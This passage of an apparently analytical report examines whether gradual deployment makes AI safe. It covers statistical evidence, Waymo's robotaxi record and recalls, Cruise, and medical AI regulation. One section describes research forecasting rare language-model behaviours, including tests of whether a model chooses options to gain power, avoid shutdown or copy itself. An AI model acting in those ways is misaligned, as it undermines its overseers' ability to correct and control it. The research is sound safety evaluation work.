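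The test is shorter because the assessor was already 90% sure before the first mile and only had to reach 95%. Somebody who began at 95% would not need to drive at all. The same prior confidence would cut the test for the once-in-10-billion-miles disaster from 30 billion miles to about 7.5 billion, if the goal were again 100 times better than the limit, but that is still far more than any test fleet could drive.

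The advantage disappears once deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which RAND's method requires about 5 billion. They argue that the extra miles protect against optimism hidden in other methods' assumptions.

Assessors can also easily be too sure of their prior confidence. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis in which the estimated chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the true risk in that case is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake in the analysis. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly wrong advance assessments can be.

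Test records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. The monitor can fail by making the car brake for no reason or by missing a real danger. The paper shows that if the log records only that a failure occurred, even a deliberately cautious reading of it can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

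### Bootstrapping confidence from safe operation

All of these calculations are meant to establish a failure rate before release. A regulator deciding on the next stage of a rollout can ask only for enough confidence that nothing will go wrong during that stage. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how far a record without failures supports such a decision. Their paper is probably the closest thing to a formal defence of gradual deployment.

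In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it has none, it will never cause this kind of mishap. If it has one, the worst case is a fault that shows up rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear soon. Bishop and colleagues assume that worst case and calculate how much further operation the record supports, which they call the confidence horizon. It depends on the ratio of future to past operation, as these figures from their paper show.

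| Further operation, compared with the clean record so far | Prior confidence needed to be 90% sure of no mishap | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 3 times as much | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| the same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| one fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| one twenty-fifth as much | 1% | 7% | 53% |

An assessor who is 90% confident at the start can therefore be 95% sure that the system will run safely for another three times as long as it already has, and 94% sure for five times as long. If it does, the longer record supports a larger step. In one of the paper's examples, a company starts with one test car and 80% prior confidence, and wants to be 90% sure of each step. After a safe month, it can run three cars for a month, and then nine for a month. If those months are also safe, it has 13 car-months of safe driving, which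 supports another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars.

The method also limits how fast a fleet can grow, because a larger fleet uses up its horizon sooner. With a constant number of cars, a year of safe driving might support five more years. If a factory keeps adding cars at a steady rate, the same confidence lasts only about a year and five months. Bishop and colleagues also model a company that suddenly quadruples production after five years. This cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the horizon takes three years to recover. A regulator could use such figures to decide when a company may expand and by how much.

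Aviation may already work roughly like this, if only implicitly. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that a new aircraft type has made only about 1,000 test flights when it enters service, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. Those tests cannot justify confidence in the type's safety over its whole lifetime. But together with careful development, they may justify enough confidence to fly a small fleet for the first six months, and that fleet's record may then justify flying for the next six. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to put to the officials who certify aircraft.

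The usefulness of bootstrapping depends on how confident the assessor is beforehand that the failure rate is zero. Someone with 50% prior confidence can be 95% sure of further safe operation for only a fifth as long as the system has already run safely, so ten safe months would justify two more. Bishop and colleagues think high prior confidence is plausible for a truck in a closed mine with a simple, thoroughly checked safety system. They do not expect it for cars sold to millions of people, whose software is complex and learned from data. For those cars, an assessor can start from the belief that the failure rate is very low instead of zero, but the simple calculation then holds only for early operation. It is hard to see what would justify high prior confidence in a general-purpose model, since nobody can list the situations it will face.

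If we start out 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a disaster, the chance that the rollout ever causes one stays below 10%, however long it lasts. That is hardly acceptable for an accident with 50 deaths. If the fault exists and its first failure is the disaster, slow growth only postpones the accident unless near misses or further tests reveal the fault first. Bishop and colleagues accept that one mishap would destroy all the confidence built up before it. They also assume that future use resembles past use and that failures are independent. Independence is least safe to assume when every copy runs the same software.

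### Why updates weaken the evidence

A clean safety record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on designing safe driverless cars, takes the strict view that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Most updates are probably improvements, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time without a failure.

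Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version needs, depending on how sure the company is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain the new version is no worse, all of those miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If the company is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old record cannot rule out the possibility that the old version was safe and the new one is not. The longer that record gets, the more of the remaining doubt is about this possibility. Starting from scratch would take fewer miles, but only if the company had separate grounds for being 90% confident in the new version.

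Gradual deployment lets developers fix problems between steps, but each fix weakens the evidence from earlier steps. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a test car kills someone, the redesign that follows could make the data on fatalities obsolete. A developer can keep more of that evidence by making small changes and leaving the safety backup alone. This is harder with a language model, because retraining changes the weights that produce all of its behaviour.

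### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models still make ordinary mistakes often enough to measure. If a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, and its errors are independent, it will get through five tries without a mistake 86% of the time and through 100 tries about 5% of the time. A high score on single tries is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get hundreds of steps right.

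Rare, dangerous behaviour needs a different approach because an ordinary-sized test will usually contain no example of it. If a model behaves well on 900 test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 300 by the rule of three, which would mean 300 failures in 90,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 900 queries by measuring how close each came to producing a failure.

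A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless after one answer might produce that behaviour once in 10,000 answers. Researchers can estimate the probability by repeating the query many times. When they are looking for one specific answer, they can also calculate it directly from the model.

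Jones and colleagues then rank the queries and look only at the most dangerous. Among 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate for the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest is a rough estimate for the worst in 100. To forecast a larger release, they need the probability for the worst query in 100,000, which is not in the sample. They estimate it by converting each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plotting the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the size of the planned release. They can also use the extended line to estimate the chance of at least one failure when each query has its own probability.

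Most of the tests concerned misuse, namely requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. One task was to use 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes in the main test of this kind, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

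A second set of tests is closer to accidents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it can act freely than when it picks from two options.

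The method works only if test queries resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, so the release differed from the test only in size. They suggest that developers could take test queries from records of past use or a small public trial, so that data from an early stage of a rollout could be used to forecast the later ones. But users find new tasks for each new model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. The experiments also made forecasts for releases at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. And a developer has to name the dangerous behaviour beforehand and have a way to recognise it, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

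## What has the rollout of driverless cars shown?

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the best test so far of whether gradual deployment makes AI safe. Waymo has released its cars in steps for years, regulators control some of those steps, and crashes are easier to count than most harm from AI. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The rollout has also exposed several dangerous driving behaviors before they hurt anyone, but at least one of the fixes failed, and federal investigators doubt that another works.

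### The steps in California

Two state agencies control the rollout in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether those cars may carry passengers. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means commercial use.

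The state tightened these rules in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, or 500,000 if it makes heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

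The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with ten times that rate would still have about a 15% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. The test can catch a plainly incompetent car, but regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case when deciding whether to let a car carry the public.

Few companies have received permission to deploy driverless cars in California. A State Assembly analysis counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six with a permit to test without one, and three that had received a permit to deploy without one. Some of the others may have run out of money or interest rather than failed on safety, so these counts are weak evidence of how strict the DMV is.

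A deployment permit covers only certain places and conditions, and expanding it takes further approvals. Waymo had hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported after the DMV approved a larger area. The company still needed approval from the utilities commission. In January it applied to cover more of northern and southern California and to use a new vehicle, and the commission approved the application on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Waymo also chose to introduce freeway rides in stages, offering them first to a select group of riders in November 2025, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025).

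Federal regulators mostly act after vehicles are on the road. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a formal notice of a software defect. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so it has often finished the repair before it files the notice.

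### What the voluntary standards add

California requires a safety case, and a voluntary standard called UL 4600 describes what a good one contains. Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. It lists topics that the safety case must cover, from unusual road users to maintenance. Developers who follow it must justify leaving out any topic, get an independent assessment, and take measurements during service that would reveal a false assumption. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or required number of test miles, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different risks.

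ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires developers to look for hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example because the software has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the hazardous groups, partly by searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

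The second standard is well suited to the failures behind the recalls described below. The sensors and computers worked, but the software either prioritized the wrong one of two reasonable aims or misinterpreted the sensor data. The standard directs engineers to look for such cases, but they can't use it to determine when they have found them all.

Drafts of a UN regulation on automated driving, prepared for adoption in 2026, take a similar approach, combining a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after release. All of these schemes depend heavily on the company, which writes the safety argument and gathers most of the evidence.

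### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. The table shows totals through June 2026, with the human figures calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
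| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The crash rates for human drivers start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the types of road included in the comparison. They then adjust for location, because crash rates vary widely even within a city and the robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts. The adjusted human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

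The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi usually collides with somebody else's car, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Correcting for unreported crashes affects the result more. According to a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, so it probably slightly understates the reduction. But Waymo uses police reports to identify its own serious crashes, and does not count a crash as serious if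 it cannot get the report. If it had missed three serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo produces all of this evidence itself, which matters when weighing it. But federal rules require the company to report the crashes, and it publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. The method has also been peer-reviewed. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over the first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 99%. The interval was wide because Waymo had had only two such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13. The later count of three crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers, narrows the interval to roughly 85% to 99%.

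A flaw in the benchmark probably could not account for all of a difference that large. Rear-end collisions are the largest remaining group of injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of them, nearly half its total, and the reduction was only 48%. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

### Deaths, freeways and the choice of comparison

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Koopman, a longtime researcher of driverless-car safety, has argued repeatedly that no company has driven enough miles to compare fatality rates, and Waymo agrees that it cannot yet do so. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's easiest test, but that test also requires that there be no deaths. At least two crashes involving Waymo cars in 2025 were fatal, both after another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, so a count of two or three is almost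 no evidence that Waymo's cars are more or less deadly.

Waymo's researchers produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the usual kinds, since the software does not drink or speed. But the simulation can't reveal deaths that only a robotaxi would cause, because it includes only crashes that human drivers had.

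Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven relatively few miles on them. This gap is important because California has since found Waymo's freeway driving to be an "imminent hazard to public safety". The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day either, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

Another objection is that the human drivers Waymo is compared with include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, but the insurer Swiss Re has helped it account for the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The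 effect of drink and distraction is still unknown, but excluding drunk and distracted drivers would have to cut the human rate of serious crashes to about a twentieth of its current level to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

Finally, the totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. The totals are a fair measure of the service's record so far, but any update makes them weaker evidence about the current software, as the first of the recalls shows.

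### The school-bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, the feature and the new release could unintentionally cause the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drive it on while children might still be crossing.

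According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo installed a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled all 3,067 affected cars. At the time the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known incident and the end of the repair. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

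The rollout worked in the sense that the fault was found before it caused harm. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first incident, and Waymo could update every car within two weeks. But tests before release had missed the fault, and outsiders observed many of the failures. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car started moving while a student was crossing the street. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

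More incidents followed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, is looking into cases in Austin from January 2026, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair.

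That does not prove that the repair failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query, and the fleet was growing, so there could have been more incidents after the repair even if the rate fell. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is looking into. Still, a lower rate would not remove the danger to children who step out in front of a moving car, and a year is a long time not to know whether a repair works.

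None of this shows up in the crash comparison, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted. Incidents like these are likely to be the most useful warnings about a rare disaster, and a regulator who watched only crash rates would have missed them.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

The process failed most clearly on freeways. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and then returned to freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

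Waymo stopped freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. A software update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when the software detected that they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, and the first cars returned to freeways on 25 June, before the whole fleet had it.

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three were on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident that week, a car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The DMV banned Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman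 said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's order covers driverless testing as well as deployment. Waymo is therefore back at the stage of testing with a safety driver on California freeways.

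On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no repair yet, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had obeyed the officer, but then something blocked its view of him. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November. Rivers, citing the recall documents, puts each recall at 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars, but that figure dates from June and was probably copied from the earlier recall.

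No collisions or injuries occurred in the closed freeway lanes, so this can be seen as a success. The cars made a small number of mistakes, someone noticed, and a regulator withdrew one part of the service while the rest continued. The April rules make such limited measures easier by letting the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed.

I think the less flattering version is closer to the truth. A repair that looked good in June was inadequate by October, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times before anybody stopped them, putting workers on foot at risk each time. A stage gate should require evidence that a repair works in situations other than the one that prompted it. The nine days between the first installation and the first return to the freeway left little time to collect that evidence.

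### Cruise and Tesla

The case of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows what happens when a company is not open with its regulator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The software mistook this for a side collision. It was designed to pull over after one, so the car drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

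Two months before the crash, the CPUC had allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and to test without a driver, saying that the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

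Few people would have thought to test for the dragging, and a single serious injury revealed it, so in that respect limiting the fleet worked. But the DMV could judge the risk only with information that Cruise held. A gate run by an outside agency is stronger than one run by the company, but only if the agency can get the evidence without relying on the company's summary.

Tesla would be a valuable comparison because, unlike Waymo, it uses cameras as its main sensors and also sells its software to private owners. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. But in its early crash reports, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what had happened, and it did not publish mileage and crash data that would support a comparison like Waymo's. Driving with an employee ready to intervene is also an earlier stage of a rollout than driving without one. Waymo's results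 therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for other robotaxis.

### Crashes that kill many people

A robotaxi carries a few people and weighs about as much as any other car, so a single crash is very unlikely to kill 50 people. A larger vehicle could do more damage. California's new rules allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time and let public bodies run small driverless transit vehicles. A truck takes longer to stop and may carry fuel or chemicals, so a good safety record for robotaxis would be only partial evidence that driverless trucks are safe.

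The other possibility is a correlated failure, and Waymo has already had mild ones. On 19 April, five cars made much the same mistake, as did seven on 18 May and three on 9 November, because they all ran similar software and met similar roadworks. The fleet could also become much larger, with reports in October that Waymo plans to expand it to 20,000 cars.

Waymo installs new software over a week or two, which gives some protection against a bad update. It doesn't protect against a trigger that reaches every car at once, such as the power cut that stalled many of its cars in San Francisco in December 2025. California now lets local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. This could limit the harm once somebody has recognised the emergency, but two minutes is too long if the cars are already doing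 something dangerous.

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a crash that killed dozens of people. By the rule of three, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than about once in 90 million miles. The true rate is surely far lower, but we know that almost entirely from our understanding of cars and how they crash.

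## What has the testing of medical AI shown?

Harm from medical software is much harder to notice than a car crash, because the patients are already ill and a late diagnosis looks much the same whether a doctor or a program caused it. Medicine has long experience of testing in stages, but mainly with drugs. Most medical AI in the United States reaches patients by an easier route than drugs do, and some of it gets no official review. Careful trials show that some of these systems work well, but such trials are uncommon, and hospitals have few ways of noticing when a system does badly.

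### What drug trials catch and what they miss

Drug companies start with laboratory and animal tests and then run trials on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, many of them healthy volunteers, and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers typically assign 300 to 3,000 patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. After approval comes phase 4, in which the company and regulators watch for side effects in ordinary use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain pass phase 3, which means that about one in 16 passes all three.

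Even a phase 3 trial is too small to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients suffered could still affect one in 1,000, or 1,000 people if a million take the drug. An increase in a harm that is common even without the drug can be just as hard to spot, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 on safety data from about 5,000 patients, which showed no extra heart attacks. The next year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not show whether Merck was right. In September 2004, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that the drug itself raised the risk. Of the 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx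 and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, and Merck withdrew the drug. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In that last trial, Vioxx roughly doubled the risk, from about 0.8% a year to 1.5%. In a six-month trial with 1,000 people in each group, that increase would mean about eight cases instead of four, a difference that chance often produces. Doctors could hardly have noticed the extra cases among their own patients, since older people with painful joints have heart attacks anyway. Only a long randomised trial could show the harm clearly, and Merck had explained away the first warning from such a trial.

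### How medical AI reaches patients

The FDA reviews software as a medical device, under different rules from those for drugs. Makers of the riskiest devices generally have to submit clinical evidence. Most others use a route called 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices in July 2025, and 96% of them had come through 510(k).

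This route does not require the maker to test the device on patients and track their outcomes. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, points out in Reuters' February 2026 special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that the earlier device may not have contained AI. Clearance by similarity makes sense if the two devices are so alike that the earlier one's safety record still applies to the new one. The record is much less likely to apply when a company adds machine learning to a product that never had it.

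Many AI devices also change after clearance, as companies retrain them on new data. A company can now agree these changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes what it intends to change and how it will test each new version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes covered by the plan need no new application, although some other changes still do. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026). Every update weakens the earlier evidence about a device, and the plans are a sensible response because the company commits to a test before it knows the result, although it also runs that test itself.

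Some health software never goes through device review. Software that supports a professional's decision is exempt if it uses validated data and the professional can independently review its recommendations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Low-risk wellness products are also exempt if they make no claims about disease. The FDA does not expect applications for some other products that may count as devices, such as medication reminders, a policy the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) describes as enforcement discretion.

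The FDA relaxed its policies on decision support software and wellness products in January 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual to make changes of that size without asking for public comment. The exemption for decision support depends on clinicians checking the program's reasoning, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept the recommendation without checking it.

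### Chatbots and other generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices. None used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA does not oversee commercial chatbots, but in research cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. MedTech Dive also reports that some medical products with generative AI have entered an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data on real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice.

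In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. It proposed judging risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action, and by what happens if its output is wrong. Because nobody can test every possible input and output, the FDA is also considering assessments modelled on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised work. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if devices were monitored more closely afterwards.

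That exchange is gradual deployment in its simplest form, and it works only as well as the monitoring does. The FDA has not decided whether to adopt it. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington's lawyers think a formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for how these devices perform. At the end of 2026, the health tools with the widest range of uses are among those with the least official testing.

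### The Swedish breast-screening trial

A silent trial, like Toronto's trial of the kidney model, is the cheapest careful way to test a system, but it cannot show whether patients do better when doctors use the system. The strongest evidence on that question comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's breast-screening programme.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc,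 *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). A scan with a wrongly low score could therefore lose its second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain this difference, which news reports called a 12% cut, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial was too small to show whether AI reduces interval cancers, let alone deaths.

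Other results were clearer. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Earlier analyses of the same trial had found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). This is good evidence that AI can safely take over part of a medical task, but it applies to one way of using AI in one country's screening programme. A hospital that buys a different AI system or lets it replace both radiologists cannot rely on this evidence.

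### The sepsis model that outsiders tested late

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, built a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model without FDA review. That year, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it based on 38,455 hospital stays.

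Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert setting the researchers tested, it missed two thirds of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model was useful mainly when it flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, and that happened with only 7% of sepsis patients.

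Another Michigan team found a likely reason in 2024. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. With data from a patient's whole stay, it ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. That fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when it used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so the 2021 figures don't describe the current version. The newer version depends less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and Epic recommends that each hospital train it on its own patients before use. The 2021 figures still show how far a weak model can spread when each hospital trusts the supplier's figures. A silent trial of a few months at any large hospital would probably have exposed the problem before anybody relied on the alerts. Tools of this kind can also go through regulatory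 review, as the FDA authorised a sepsis program from another company, Prenosis, in 2024.

### Recalls and reported injuries

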